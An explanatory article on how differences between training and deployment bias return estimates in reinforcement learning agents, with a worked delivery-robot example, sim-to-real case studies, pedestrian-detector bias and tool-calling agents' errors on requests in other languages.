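# Distribution shift between training and deployment as a source of bias in reinforcement learning agents

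## What a return estimate is and how it becomes biased

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that makes decisions, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It suits problems that require a long series of decisions, each affecting the situation in which the next is made, such as walking, driving or steering a drone through a building. The trial and error seldom happens where the agent will work, because real robots are slow, they break, and they can hurt people while they are still learning. Engineers usually train the agent in a simulator or on recordings before deploying it.

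Distribution shift is any difference between training and deployment in the situations the agent encounters, how the world responds to its actions, or what earns reward. An engineer who uses the agent's performance in training to predict its performance in deployment will then be wrong, and will usually overestimate it. The agent may also have learned behaviour that works in the simulator but fails in the real world.

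### States, rewards and returns

Suppose a delivery robot has to get from a depot to a loading bay. At any moment it is in some *state*, which for this robot can simply be its position. It takes an *action*, such as a step forward, receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative, and enters a new state. The new state usually depends partly on chance. The *transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ are the chances of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If they depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the robot got there, the set-up is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form of the problem. Real robots rarely observe their full state. They have a camera image or a wheel reading, and two different corridors can look the same. The robot's *policy*, $\pi$, is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes.

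The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards sometimes counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it from time $t$ onwards as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma$ below 1 the sum stays finite even if the run never ends (so long as the rewards are bounded), and the agent has a reason to hurry: at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps for 0.84. Murphy also reads $1 - \gamma$ as the probability that the run stops at the next step. Where the length of a run is known in advance, $\gamma$ can be 1 and every reward counts in full.

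A single run's return depends partly on luck. The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ averages over that luck by giving the expected return of an agent that starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. Its value at the start of the run is the policy's expected return, $J(\pi)$, which an operator would like to know before the robot leaves the depot.

### Where the experience comes from

Nobody can look $J(\pi)$ up. It has to come from experience, and the experience comes from a training environment of one of three kinds.

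A simulator is a program that specifies how the world responds. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), modern simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, which no laboratory could do with hardware. This scale requires approximations, such as treating bodies as perfectly rigid when real ones bend. Even where the equations are right, somebody has to choose a value for friction, which is hard to measure and changes as parts wear.

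The description of the world can also be learned from data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes model-free methods, which learn a policy or value function directly from experience, from model-based ones, which first learn how the environment behaves and then use that model to find a policy. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a model-based method in which a neural network learns to predict the next state, and possibly the reward, from the current state and action. The algorithm then uses the network to simulate runs, scores the policy on them, and adjusts the policy to raise the score. Training several networks gives a steadier estimate than training one.

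Finally, the agent can learn directly from a log of states, actions and rewards recorded while another policy, often a human operator, was in control. This data comes from the real environment rather than a simulator, but it shows only the results of the actions that policy took.

### Return bias

Each of these sources yields an estimate $\hat J(\pi)$ of what the policy will earn. Its *return bias* is the expected estimate minus the true expected return in deployment:

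$$B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\hat J(\pi)] - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)$$

The expectation averages over the randomness in the simulated runs and, for a log or a learned model, over the randomness in which data were collected. A positive $B$ means the estimate is too high on average. Simulating more runs reduces noise but not bias, because every run comes from the same wrong environment.

The gap between simulated and real performance has two related definitions. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the simulated score minus the real score on any one measure, and traces it to mismatches in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. Aljalbout and colleagues use the absolute difference in expected return, which they call the performance gap. The sign is worth keeping in a forecast, because an operator who plans for too little return is in much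 less trouble than one who plans for too much.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a particular policy performs in them. A simulator that models ice very badly can still give perfect forecasts for a robot that never goes near ice, so a simulator's bias depends on which policy is being evaluated.

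### Statistical bias and unfair treatment

"Bias" also means the unfair treatment of some people compared with others, and this is the more common meaning in public discussion of AI. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) gives both meanings a single neutral definition, deviation from a standard. The bias is statistical if the standard is a true quantity, such as a population average or an expected return, and moral if the standard is a moral norm. A system can be biased by one standard and not by another. The paper's example is a self-driving car that learns only from Pittsburgh traffic. It may have no statistical bias relative to Pittsburgh but a lot relative to the whole United States, where its makers intend to sell it.

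Bias in a return estimate is a statistical error, and it need not be unfair to anyone, as when a robot overestimates its return on an empty ledge. But a statistical error can become unfair when it affects some people more than others. Danks and London give an example that also involves distribution shift. A healthcare system is moved from a research hospital to a rural clinic, and its predictions are now off because the clinic differs from the hospital. If the system also allocates care as though the clinic had the hospital's resources, its errors become morally flawed decisions about patients.

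In navigation, bias usually arises because a policy's expected return is an average over everyone the robot meets. A group that makes up 3% of the encounters has only about 3% of the weight in that average, so training can raise the average while serving that group badly. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (Londoño, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) describes this mechanism: a learner trained on data that misrepresent the population optimises for the better represented groups because they account for most of the score.

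Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors, which driving systems use to find people in camera images, on four sets of street photographs. On average the detectors missed 23.8% of adults and 43.9% of children. Only 591 of the 20,115 pedestrians with an age label were children, so the overall miss rate is about 24.3%, close to the adult rate. A simulator that used 24.3% would predict misses fairly well on an ordinary street but poorly outside a school. If half the pedestrians there were children, the same detectors would miss about 34%. Li and colleagues suggest that children are hard to detect because they take up fewer pixels, so scarce data may not be the cause, and more photographs of children would not make them any larger in the image.

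The comparison of day and night comes closer to a shift between training and deployment. The detectors missed 17.2% of male and 17.3% of female pedestrians in daylight, and 33.2% and 36.6% at night. A team that tested only by day would have underestimated the miss rate at night by about half and found almost no difference between the sexes. The day and night photographs come largely from different collections, so darkness may not account for all of the change.

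Avoiding moral bias can also require accepting statistical bias. Danks and London point out that a designer might deliberately train a healthcare system on data that differ from the present population, because the present population reflects an injustice that the system should not prolong.

### The ledge and the long way round

The delivery robot can take two routes to the loading bay. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the safe route takes 25 steps and the route along a ledge takes 10. Every step gives a reward of $-2$, and reaching the bay gives $+100$. Each step on the ledge has a probability $p$ of a slip, which gives an additional $-100$ and ends the run. Rewards are not discounted.

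The safe route involves no chance at all:

$$J_{\text{safe}} = 100 - 25 \times 2 = 50$$

On the ledge the robot gets through all ten steps with probability $(1-p)^{10}$ and collects 100. Otherwise it slips somewhere and loses 100. The step costs need slightly more care, because a robot that slips early takes fewer steps. It takes step $k$ only if it survived the $k-1$ steps before, which has probability $(1-p)^{k-1}$, and adding these up for $k = 1$ to $10$ gives an expected $[1-(1-p)^{10}]/p$ steps. So

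$$J_{\text{ledge}}(p) = 100(1-p)^{10} - 100\left[1-(1-p)^{10}\right] - 2\,\frac{1-(1-p)^{10}}{p}$$

The factor $(1-p)^{10}$ reduces the reward of 100 by the same amount as a discount factor of $1-p$ applied over ten steps. Murphy interprets discounting as a chance of stopping, but here the robot also receives a penalty for stopping.

In the simulator, $p = 0.01$. The robot reaches the bay in 90.4% of runs, and

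$$J_{\text{ledge}}(0.01) \approx 90.44 - 9.56 - 19.12 \approx 61.8$$

That beats 50, so an agent that trains in this simulator learns to take the ledge. In reality the ledge is wetter than whoever built the simulator thought, and $p = 0.05$:

$$J_{\text{ledge}}(0.05) \approx 59.87 - 40.13 - 16.05 \approx 3.7$$

The return bias of the ledge policy is therefore $61.8 - 3.7$, or about 58. Nearly all of it comes from runs that finish in the simulator but fail in the world. The chance of finishing drops by about 31 percentage points, and each run that fails instead of finishing lowers the return by 200, so the average return falls by about 61. This is offset by about 3 because failed runs are short and incur fewer step penalties.

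More simulation would not have exposed the error. A simulated ledge run returns either 80 or a value between −102 and −120, with a standard deviation of about 56. The average is typically within about 6 of 61.8 after 100 runs and within about 0.6 after 10,000. More runs give a more precise estimate of the return in simulation, but they don't measure the return in deployment.

The safe route's return does not depend on $p$, so its estimate has no bias in the same faulty simulator. The choice between the routes is more sensitive to $p$ than the gap between 1% and 5% suggests. The ledge returns 53.2 at $p = 0.015$ and 45.1 at $p = 0.02$, falling below the safe route's 50 near $p = 0.017$. The ledge therefore becomes the worse route if the agent slips about seven more times per thousand steps than it does in the simulator.

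### Two losses

The harm from the faulty simulator can be measured by the error in the estimate, which is 58, or by the return the robot loses, which is about 46 because it takes a route worth 3.7 when one worth 50 was available. Murphy uses the standard term *regret* for the second kind of shortfall, measured against a reference policy, which here is the best route in the real yard.

The return lost equals the bias of the route the agent chose, minus the bias of the route it should have chosen, minus the margin by which the chosen route led in the simulator. Here that is $58.1 - 0 - 11.8 = 46.3$. The operator expected 61.8 and received 58.1 less, but no route could have earned 11.8 of that shortfall. Because one bias is subtracted from the other, even a large error does not affect the decision if it is the same for both routes. If the simulator left out a fixed charge of 20 for every run,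 both estimates would be 20 too high and the ranking of the routes would stay the same.

With other slip rates the losses come apart completely:

| Slip rate in simulator | Slip rate in reality | Route chosen | Estimated return | True return | Return bias | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | ledge | 62 | 4 | 58 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | ledge | 62 | 53 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | safe | 50 | 50 | 0 | 12 |

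The error in the bottom row is hard to detect in practice. If the simulator underestimates the return from the ledge, the robot takes the long way round and earns exactly the 50 that the engineer forecast, so nothing in its record suggests that the ledge was worth 62.

A small gap is therefore a poor goal on its own. Aljalbout and colleagues define the objective of transfer from simulation to reality as finding the policy with the smallest performance gap. Taken literally, this would favor a robot that never leaves the depot, since it earns no reward in either environment. They presumably want a policy that also performs well, but the formula omits that requirement.

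Value estimates can also be biased when training and deployment are identical. Many algorithms estimate the value of each available action and act on the highest estimate, which tends to be too high. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) compares ways of correcting for this on video games. In Space Invaders, the algorithm with the best return had value estimates that were far too low. Another algorithm underestimated values even more and scored lower, so bias alone did not determine the ranking. The paper suggests that biased estimates sometimes help because they change how the agent explores. It also finds that keeping the bias near zero worked more reliably across games than fixing any one degree of correction in advance, so an engineer who does not yet know which errors will matter still has a reason to want accurate estimates.

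## Finding where training and deployment differ

The engineer who built the ledge simulator had no special reason to suspect the one number in it that was wrong. A practical way to start is therefore to list every way training and deployment could differ, with a value for each side, before deciding which differences matter. The four kinds of mismatch that Liu and colleagues name (observations, actions, transitions and rewards) can serve as headings. For a mobile robot, it helps to add headings for the starting conditions and for the behaviour of people and other robots. That behaviour is formally part of the transitions, but it is so hard to simulate that it deserves its own heading.

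Some mismatches lower the return estimate, but most raise it. Simulators tend to leave out things that make the task harder, such as noise, delay and wear, and training favours whatever behaviour happens to work in the simulator.

### Six places to look

A simulated robot can read the exact distance to every obstacle, while a real one must estimate it from a camera that may have shifted. Mahajan and Zhang (2023), in *Generalization Across Observation Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, list common causes of observation mismatch: a sensor fitted in a slightly different position, a new calibration, an upgrade to another type of sensor, and wear. They prove limits on how much value a policy can lose when its sensors change, assuming that no observation can come from two different states. Two identical corridors break that assumption because the robot cannot tell from its camera which one it is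 in, and the guarantee can then fail. Observation mismatches nearly always bias the performance estimate upward, because the robot picks actions that suit a situation it is not in.

Mismatched actions are commands that have a different effect on the real machine than in simulation. A simulated robot may reach the commanded speed at once, but a real one receives the command late and takes time to accelerate. A robot moving at 2 metres per second travels another 20 centimetres during a delay of 0.1 seconds. This extra distance raises the estimate in a crowded passage but hardly changes it in an empty yard.

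Transitions can differ in the ledge's slip rate, the grip of the tyres and what happens in a collision. The Habitat simulator, for example, let robots slide along walls that would have stopped real robots. The bias can go in either direction. If an engineer who is unsure about friction deliberately makes the simulated floor too slippery, the forecast will be too low.

The robot can also behave exactly as it did in the simulator but receive a different reward. For example, the customer may pay less for a late parcel, and because the simulator ignores this, its estimate is too high. Training rewards also often contain extra terms that exist only to help the agent learn, and a total that includes them should not be read as a forecast of completed deliveries. *NavRL++* (Xu, Jin and Shimada, 2026) trains a navigation policy for drones and four-legged robots on a weighted sum of six terms. One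 is a bonus for every step survived. Another penalises a drone for leaving the range of heights between its start and its goal, because it could otherwise avoid every obstacle by flying over it.

The expected return is an average over the places where runs begin, so it can change when the starting places do. Suppose the robot always starts from the main depot in training, where the safe route earns 50, but one real run in five starts from a second depot 40 steps from the bay. Those runs earn $100 - 40 \times 2 = 20$, so the true average is $0.8 \times 50 + 0.2 \times 20 = 44$ and the forecast of 50 is 6 too high. If the simulator is otherwise accurate, the engineer can correct this by simulating some runs from the second depot and reweighting the average.

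The direction of the bias is hardest to predict when the difference lies in how other agents behave. In NavRL++, the simulated obstacles move at up to 1.5 metres per second and change direction at random at least every two seconds. Real pedestrians look where they are going and often step aside, so this kind of simulator may underestimate the return in deployment. A crowd that gathers to film the robot has the opposite effect. If a company trains one robot alone and then deploys twenty, all twenty will also head for the same ledge.

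### Wrong numbers and missing effects

A simulator defines a family of models $P_\theta(s' \mid s, a)$, where $\theta$ stands for environment parameters such as friction or delay. If some value of $\theta$ reproduces the real transition probabilities, any mismatch with the real environment comes from a wrong parameter value, and tuning $\theta$ can remove it entirely. If no value does, the simulator is missing an effect, and tuning can only find the closest model in the family.

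Suppose, for example, that the ledge's slip rate varies from day to day instead of staying at 0.05. The robot slips with probability 0.01 per step on the half of days when the ledge is dry, and 0.09 on the half when it is wet. By the earlier formula, the expected return from the ledge is 61.8 on dry days and −35.7 on wet ones, an average of 13.0. An engineer who sends the robot across many times and divides slips by steps will get a slip rate of about 0.043. With that value, the simulator predicts a return of 12.1, very close to the true average.

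The tuned simulator is still wrong every day, by about 48 too high when it is wet and 50 too low when it is dry. The best behaviour is to take the ledge on dry days and the safe route on wet ones, which earns an average of 55.9, but the robot cannot learn this in the simulator even if it carries a rain sensor, because one route is always better at any single slip rate. Below a slip rate of about 0.017, the agent learns to take the ledge every day and earns 13.0 in deployment. Above that, it learns to take the safe route every day and earns 50. The tuned value of 0.043 also blends wet and dry days, so it will no longer fit if the winter is wetter than the test period.

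Engineers can detect a missing effect by fitting the same parameter under different conditions. If the best value for friction changes when the robot carries a heavier parcel, the friction model probably lacks something that depends on load. The engineer can then extend the model to include the missing effect and measure it like any other parameter. Extending the model can also require changing the state. For example, a simulator that carries out every command immediately has no delay to tune. Once the engineer adds a delay, the robot's next position depends on commands it sent earlier, so the state has to include the commands still waiting.

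### One disturbance at a time

A list of differences between training and deployment can run to dozens of items, and the engineer needs to know which ones seriously hurt performance. Xu and colleagues took a policy trained in a clean simulator and tested it with disturbances they knew from earlier deployments. The test areas measured 40 by 40 metres and held 300 to 400 fixed obstacles and 60 to 100 moving ones.

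| Disturbance | Size | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses moving obstacles | 30% of detections dropped | more than 5% |
| Noise in estimated distances and speeds | random errors averaging zero | about 1–3% |
| Late observations | 0 to 0.1 s | about 1–3% |
| Late actions | 0 to 0.04 s | about 1–3% |
| Weaker or stronger response to speed commands | 60% to 140% of normal | about 1–3% |
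| All of them together | as above | more than 10%, and more than 15% in the densest area |

Missed obstacles lower the success rate most. With every disturbance active, the policy reached its goal in 86.5%, 81.1% and 76.5% of runs at the three densities. Given the size of the drop, the success rate in the clean simulator must have been about 90% or more in the densest area. Xu and colleagues describe the combined effect as compounded, but the drops from the individual disturbances add up to at least 9%, so most of the combined effect could be their sum.

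These losses depend heavily on the task. When nothing moved except the robot, the same policy succeeded in at least 99.6% of runs with all the disturbances on. Missed detections affect only moving obstacles, so they could do no harm there. The order of the losses also depends on how large each disturbance is and on what the reward measures. Noise had only a modest effect on success but caused the largest increase in jerky movement, so an operator who pays for battery power might worry about it first.

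Xu and colleagues also varied how often the robot chooses an action, using a policy they had trained further with the disturbances included. It succeeded in 94.1% of runs at 50 decisions per second, 93.2% at 10, 91.1% at 5 and 84.7% at 2. At two decisions per second and a top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot can travel a metre before it reacts. Most of the loss again came from moving obstacles, where success fell from 88.3% to 72.9%. The real robots ran at 20 decisions per second, where the simulated success rate was 94.0%. That is only 0.1 percentage points lower than at 50, so a difference that looks large in a list of mismatches had almost no effect on success.

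A test of this kind can cover only the disturbances its designers thought of. As a partial check, Xu and colleagues moved the policy to a second simulator with different physics, sensor models and robot mass. At three densities of moving obstacles, it succeeded in 94%, 85% and 81% of runs, compared with 92%, 88% and 84% in the first simulator. With 100 runs at each density, these differences could be due to chance. The result is reassuring about the change in physics but less so about people, because both simulators use artificial moving obstacles. The policy also flew a real drone and walked a real four-legged robot past pedestrians, but the paper reports no success rate for those runs.

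### A simulated car and a real van

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved a driving policy from CARLA, a widely used simulator, to a full-size electric van. They had to deal with two large mismatches.

In the CARLA simulator, the policy received a perfect overhead map of its surroundings. On the van, it had one forward-facing camera. A program labelled the road, vehicles, pedestrians and so on in each image, then projected the labels onto flat ground to draw a similar map. Huang and colleagues compared the two maps on 200 simulated images. The camera map correctly marked 79% of the road ahead, but it marked 51% of the whole map as road when the true figure was 31%. Its lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights overlapped with the true ones by less than 1%.

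The vehicles also steer differently. The simulated car has 2.875 metres between its axles, and its front wheels turn by up to 70 degrees. For the van, the figures are 3.67 metres and 38.5 degrees. In the paper's simple geometric model, a vehicle with axle distance $L$ and wheel angle $\delta$ follows a circle of radius $L / \tan\delta$. A command to turn the wheels half way therefore puts the simulated car on a circle of radius 4.1 metres and the van on one of 10.5 metres. If the car's commands were sent directly to the van, it would take every bend far too wide.

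The model here has the right form but a wrong number, which Huang and colleagues corrected. They trained the policy to choose a curvature and a speed, then used a short formula with the van's own measurements to convert these into steering and throttle. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes. But calibration cannot give the van a view behind it or let it turn as tightly as the simulated car. At full lock, the formula gives a turning radius of about 1 metre for the car and 4.6 metres for the van.

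Tests inside CARLA measured the effect of the observations alone. In the same simulated car, the original policy completed 57% of its routes with the perfect map and 20% with the camera map. With the new controls and further training on camera maps, the policy completed 27%. The difference between 6 and 8 successes in 30 runs is too small to show that the extra training helped. Of the retrained policy's 22 failures, 13 were red-light violations, as one might expect when the map hardly shows traffic lights.

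Changing the town lowered performance even more. The policy had trained in a single simulated town, and in four others it completed between 0% and 10% of routes, even with the perfect map and the original controls. If the engineers had measured only the camera and the steering, however accurately, they would have missed the difference with the largest effect.

The real van succeeded in 18 of 20 trials at following a car, 16 of 20 at avoiding an obstacle and 15 of 20 at a stop sign. These rates are far above the 27% in the simulator, but the difference mostly reflects the tasks. The van drove short, simple scenarios at no more than 15 kilometres per hour, while the simulated routes ran through dense traffic with signals. A second policy, trained with a different reward and installed on the van in the same way, had completed 20% of the simulated routes. On the road, it succeeded in 14 of 20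 trials at following a car, 5 of 20 at avoiding an obstacle and 2 of 20 at a stop sign. No simulated run of either policy had ended in a stop-sign violation, so the simulated scores did not indicate that the two policies would differ so much at a real stop sign.

### Agents that call tools

The same list applies to software agents. A tool-calling agent is a language model that carries out requests by writing commands to other programs, such as a weather service or a booking system. Its observations are the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools and whatever the tools return. Its actions are the commands, and the transitions are the tools' responses, including timeouts and errors. The reward may depend on cost and speed as well as correctness.

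Liu and colleagues illustrate a mismatch in observations with requests in different languages. OpenAI's GPT-5 made errors on 13.5% of requests in English and 28.5% in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next-80B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. A developer who tested these 2025 models only in English would have overestimated their success on Chinese requests by 15 percentage points for GPT-5 and 41 for Qwen. The developer would also have chosen the worse model for Chinese requests, because Qwen led by 8 points in English but trailed by 18 in Chinese.

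The figures come from *Lost in Execution*, by Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026). They used part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard English test in which each request comes with several possible tools. They had GPT-5 translate the requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language with much less text available for training, and speakers of each language checked the translations. The tools stayed in English. An answer counted as correct only if the tool's name, setting names and values all exactly matched the expected ones.

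Most of the new errors were values in the wrong language. The model understood the request and chose the right tool but filled in a value, such as a city name, in Chinese. To check this explanation, Luo and colleagues translated everything in the request except the words that the tool needed. Errors fell sharply for several models, in some cases to the English level or below, so the models could evidently read the Chinese. The Igbo results support the same explanation. All five models that Liu and colleagues list made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese because they seldom copied Igbo words into commands. The remaining Igbo errors were more often real misunderstandings.

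Telling the model to write values in English helped, and so did translating the request beforehand or the values afterwards, but none of these brought performance back to its level in English, partly because the scoring was strict. The checkers accepted "a large bed" as a translation of "queen-size bed", but a model that then asked for a large bed got no credit. Even in English, rewording the requests caused many more failures. The increase in errors is therefore a fair estimate for a tool that accepts only exact English values, but too high for a more forgiving one. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, found that additional training on correct examples made the language of the values much more consistent.

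The language of the tool descriptions also affects how well agents perform. In *SEATauBench* (2026), agents completed 68% of tasks on the first attempt when all the descriptions were in English and 55% when they were in a mixture of five languages.

The evidence suggests that no one kind of disturbance is always the most harmful. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with 22 disturbances, grouped under the same four headings that Liu and colleagues used. Disturbed observations lowered performance by less than 5 percentage points, confusing extra tools by 10 to 20, tool errors by about 30, and misleading information about the tools' cost or speed by about 40. The disturbed observations were typing errors and rewordings, however, so the small drop may not hold for others, such as a change of language. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) grouped disturbances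 differently and found that altered tool outputs did the most harm.

Predicting the loss in deployment requires multiplying each of these figures by how often the disturbance occurs. Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call fail in every test of tool errors. If one call in fifty fails in practice, a loss of 30 points per failure lowers the overall success rate by about 0.6 points.

### An inventory for the delivery robot

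The table below fills in the inventory for the delivery robot, again with invented values. Only the slip rate was used to calculate the earlier returns of 61.8 and 3.7. One column records how each value is known, because a guess and a measurement look alike once both are numbers in a simulator. If the slip rate of 0.05 comes from 10 slips in 200 steps, for example, the true rate probably lies between about 0.02 and 0.08. That whole range is above 0.017, so the engineer can already reject the ledge as an everyday route without knowing its return precisely.

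| Component | Training | Deployment | How it is known | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Robot detects every pedestrian | Robot misses 1 in 10 at dusk | Staff check video from test drives | Up |
| Actions | Commands take effect at once | Delay of 0.15 s | Times in the motor log | Up, mainly near people |
| Transitions: slips | 0.01 per step on the ledge | 0.05 per step | 10 slips in 200 test steps | Up by 58 on the ledge if the rate is constant; none on the safe route |
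| Transitions: weather | No such variable | Ledge is worse when wet | Operators' reports, no measurements | Up on wet days, down on dry ones |
| Rewards | No charge for lateness | Customer deducts 20 for a late parcel | Contract | Up, more on the longer route |
| Starting conditions | Always the main depot | Second depot for 1 run in 5 | Dispatch schedule | Up by 6 on the safe route |
| Other agents | Pedestrians move at random | Most step aside, a few block the way | Guess after a week of watching | Unknown |

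## Bias inherited from recorded data

Several entries in the delivery robot's inventory come from records: video of test drives, a motor log, and 200 steps along the ledge. A model fitted to records reproduces their patterns, including patterns that come from how people made the records. Operators choose when and where to record, sensors miss events, and staff make data-entry mistakes. Even a complete and accurate record shows only how people behaved in the past, and the new system may be meant to improve on that behaviour.

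A reinforcement learning agent can inherit these patterns when developers use recorded data to build the environment model it trains in, to train the vision system it depends on, or to show it the actions of whoever did the job before.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Machine learning has standard names for the ways recorded data can differ from the data a model receives in deployment. Let $x$ be the model's input, such as the weather, and $y$ the outcome it predicts, such as the return from a run.

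In *covariate shift*, the mix of observations $P(x)$ changes, but the chances of each outcome for a given observation, $P(y \mid x)$, stay the same. Suppose the log holds 100 runs along the ledge, 90 from dry days and 10 from wet ones, because somebody has to fetch a robot that slips and nobody wants to do it in the rain. In deployment, half the days are wet. The ledge returns 61.8 on dry days and −35.7 on wet ones, so the log will average about

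$$0.9 \times 61.8 + 0.1 \times (-35.7) \approx 52.0$$

The true average is 13.0. Every run in the log is genuine, but the skewed mix of runs alone raises the estimate by 39, to 52. This changes the decision, because 52 is higher than the safe route's 50.

In *label shift*, outcomes become more or less common, but the distribution of sensor readings for each outcome stays the same, so $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ does not. Suppose a vibration sensor gives a warning before 90% of slips and before 10% of safe steps. If 1% of steps end in a slip, a warning means a slip about 8% of the time. If 5% do, a warning means a slip about 32% of the time. A robot that learned to ignore warnings at the 1% slip rate would be wrong to ignore them at the 5% rate.

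*Concept shift* is a change in $P(y \mid x)$ in which $P(x \mid y)$ does not stay fixed. If the yard's owner covers the ledge with a rough coating, rain no longer makes it slippery, and earlier runs recorded on the wet ledge become misleading.

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so a new policy can cause covariate shift even if the world has not changed. Any policy that improves on the operators' driving will probably take the robot into situations the operators seldom recorded.

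### Five sources of bias

*Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the paper by Danks and London, also sorts biases by where they enter a system.

| Source | How the bias arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data differ from the population or norm that the system should serve | A car for the whole United States learns only from Pittsburgh |
| Algorithmic focus | The system uses or ignores particular information | A designer leaves out a legally protected trait that helps prediction |
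| Algorithmic processing | The algorithm is itself a biased estimator | Smoothing stops a model from fitting noise |
| Transfer context | Somebody uses the system outside its intended setting | A car made for American roads drives in the United Kingdom, where traffic keeps left |
| Interpretation | A person or another program misreads the output | An analyst treats a regression coefficient as the strength of a cause |

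Training-data bias and transfer-context bias can cause identical driving errors. Danks and London distinguish them by where the makers intended the car to be used. When a car trained on American roads has trouble in Britain, the problem is bad training data if its makers meant it for worldwide use, and they need to collect more. If they meant it only for the United States, whoever shipped it to Britain is at fault, and the simplest remedy is to use it only where it was meant to be used. An engineer therefore has to write down where a robot is supposed to work before anyone can say whether its data are biased.

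Danks and London give moral reasons for accepting a statistical bias, and also the practical reason that a biased estimator can be more reliable when data are scarce. Suppose the robot has taken 20 steps on the ledge without slipping. The obvious estimate of the slip rate is zero, but a robot on a ledge with a true rate of 0.05 would take 20 clean steps 36% of the time. A common correction adds one imaginary slip and one imaginary safe step, which gives 1 in 22, or 0.045. This estimate is biased, since it averages 0.091 over 20 steps when the true rate is 0.05. But it keeps the robot off the ledge until there have been about 57 clean steps, and at that true rate the robot would get so far without a slip only about 5% of the time. The drawback is that a robot with a perfectly safe ledge takes the long way round for a while.

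### Records behind an environment model

An environment model fitted to a log reproduces the log's mix of conditions. If the engineer pools the 100 ledge runs and divides slips by steps, the estimated slip rate is about 0.016, whereas an equal mix of days gives 0.043. The pooled estimate is just below the break-even rate, so an agent that trains in the pooled model learns to take the ledge.

Some actions rarely appear in recorded data. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* describes a policy for deciding when to give breathless patients a drug that removes fluid. The researchers used hospital records to model how patients move between states of health, then used that model to find the policy. Such a model can give badly wrong values to treatments that doctors rarely tried in a given state, so the researchers kept the policy close to what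 doctors had done and used pessimistic estimates where data were scarce.

They also used the model to predict how many patients would die under the doctors' own policy, and compared the prediction with actual deaths in records they had set aside. A mismatch would mean either that doctors had changed their habits or that the model's states left out something doctors respond to. This is a useful test of the model under the old policy, but it provides little evidence about treatments the doctors avoided, which a new policy may choose.

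### Records behind a vision system

A navigation policy usually acts on the output of a detector trained on photographs, so it cannot slow down for a child the detector has missed. The error can also affect the reward. If the same detector decides when the robot has passed too close to someone, and it misses one child in five, the robot is penalized for only four of every five close passes to children. The missed detections therefore make its driving unsafe and its recorded return too high.

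The pedestrian tests by Li and colleagues are the most detailed evidence here on which pedestrians detectors miss, but their finding about skin tone changed completely between versions of the paper. The 2023 preprint, *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, reported that detectors missed 38.6% of dark-skinned pedestrians and 31.1% of light-skinned ones. Two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of this gap, with differences of 31 and 28 percentage points. The average difference across the other six was about a quarter of a point.

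The skin-tone gap disappears in the final journal version, where the average difference is less than one point at every level of image contrast and in both wet and dry weather. YOLOX and RetinaNet miss light-skinned people slightly more often in both kinds of weather. The gap between children and adults remains, at 20.1 points compared with 19.7 in the earlier version, and detectors still miss more women than men at night.

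The trade outlet Just Auto covered the preprint in 2023 and attributed the skin-tone gap to training photographs that show more light-skinned people. That explanation was reasonable, but the gap later disappeared. A model can perform no worse on a group that is scarce in its training data, so an engineer has to measure the error as well as count the photographs. The skin-tone result is still based on narrower evidence than the age result, because all 3,513 skin-tone labels come from one of the four photograph collections.

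Li and colleagues also checked whether the scarcity of children in their test photographs had distorted the comparison. They removed adults at random until only a fifth remained, and the gap stayed between 20 and 22 points. This rules out one kind of sampling problem in the test, but it doesn't show whether more children in the training photographs would help, since the detectors stayed the same.

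The tests probably understate how many people a detector misses on a real street. Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. They also didn't test any car company's own detector. Just Auto quotes Jie Zhang, one of the researchers, arguing that manufacturers build on the same open models and must have similar problems. That may be true, but a company that retrains a model on its own video changes the training data, which could change the size of the gap.

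### Records of a past driver

A log of a person's decisions lacks the situations that person was skilled enough to avoid. The classic example is ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. ALVINN learned by copying a driver, without any reward, so it was not a reinforcement learning agent, but a reinforcement learning agent that learns from a log has the same problem.

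Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a network that learned to steer from camera images of 30 by 32 pixels by copying a person who drove at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes. Because the driver stayed in the middle of the road, the training data contained no examples of steering back from the edge, although the network's own small errors would eventually take the vehicle there.

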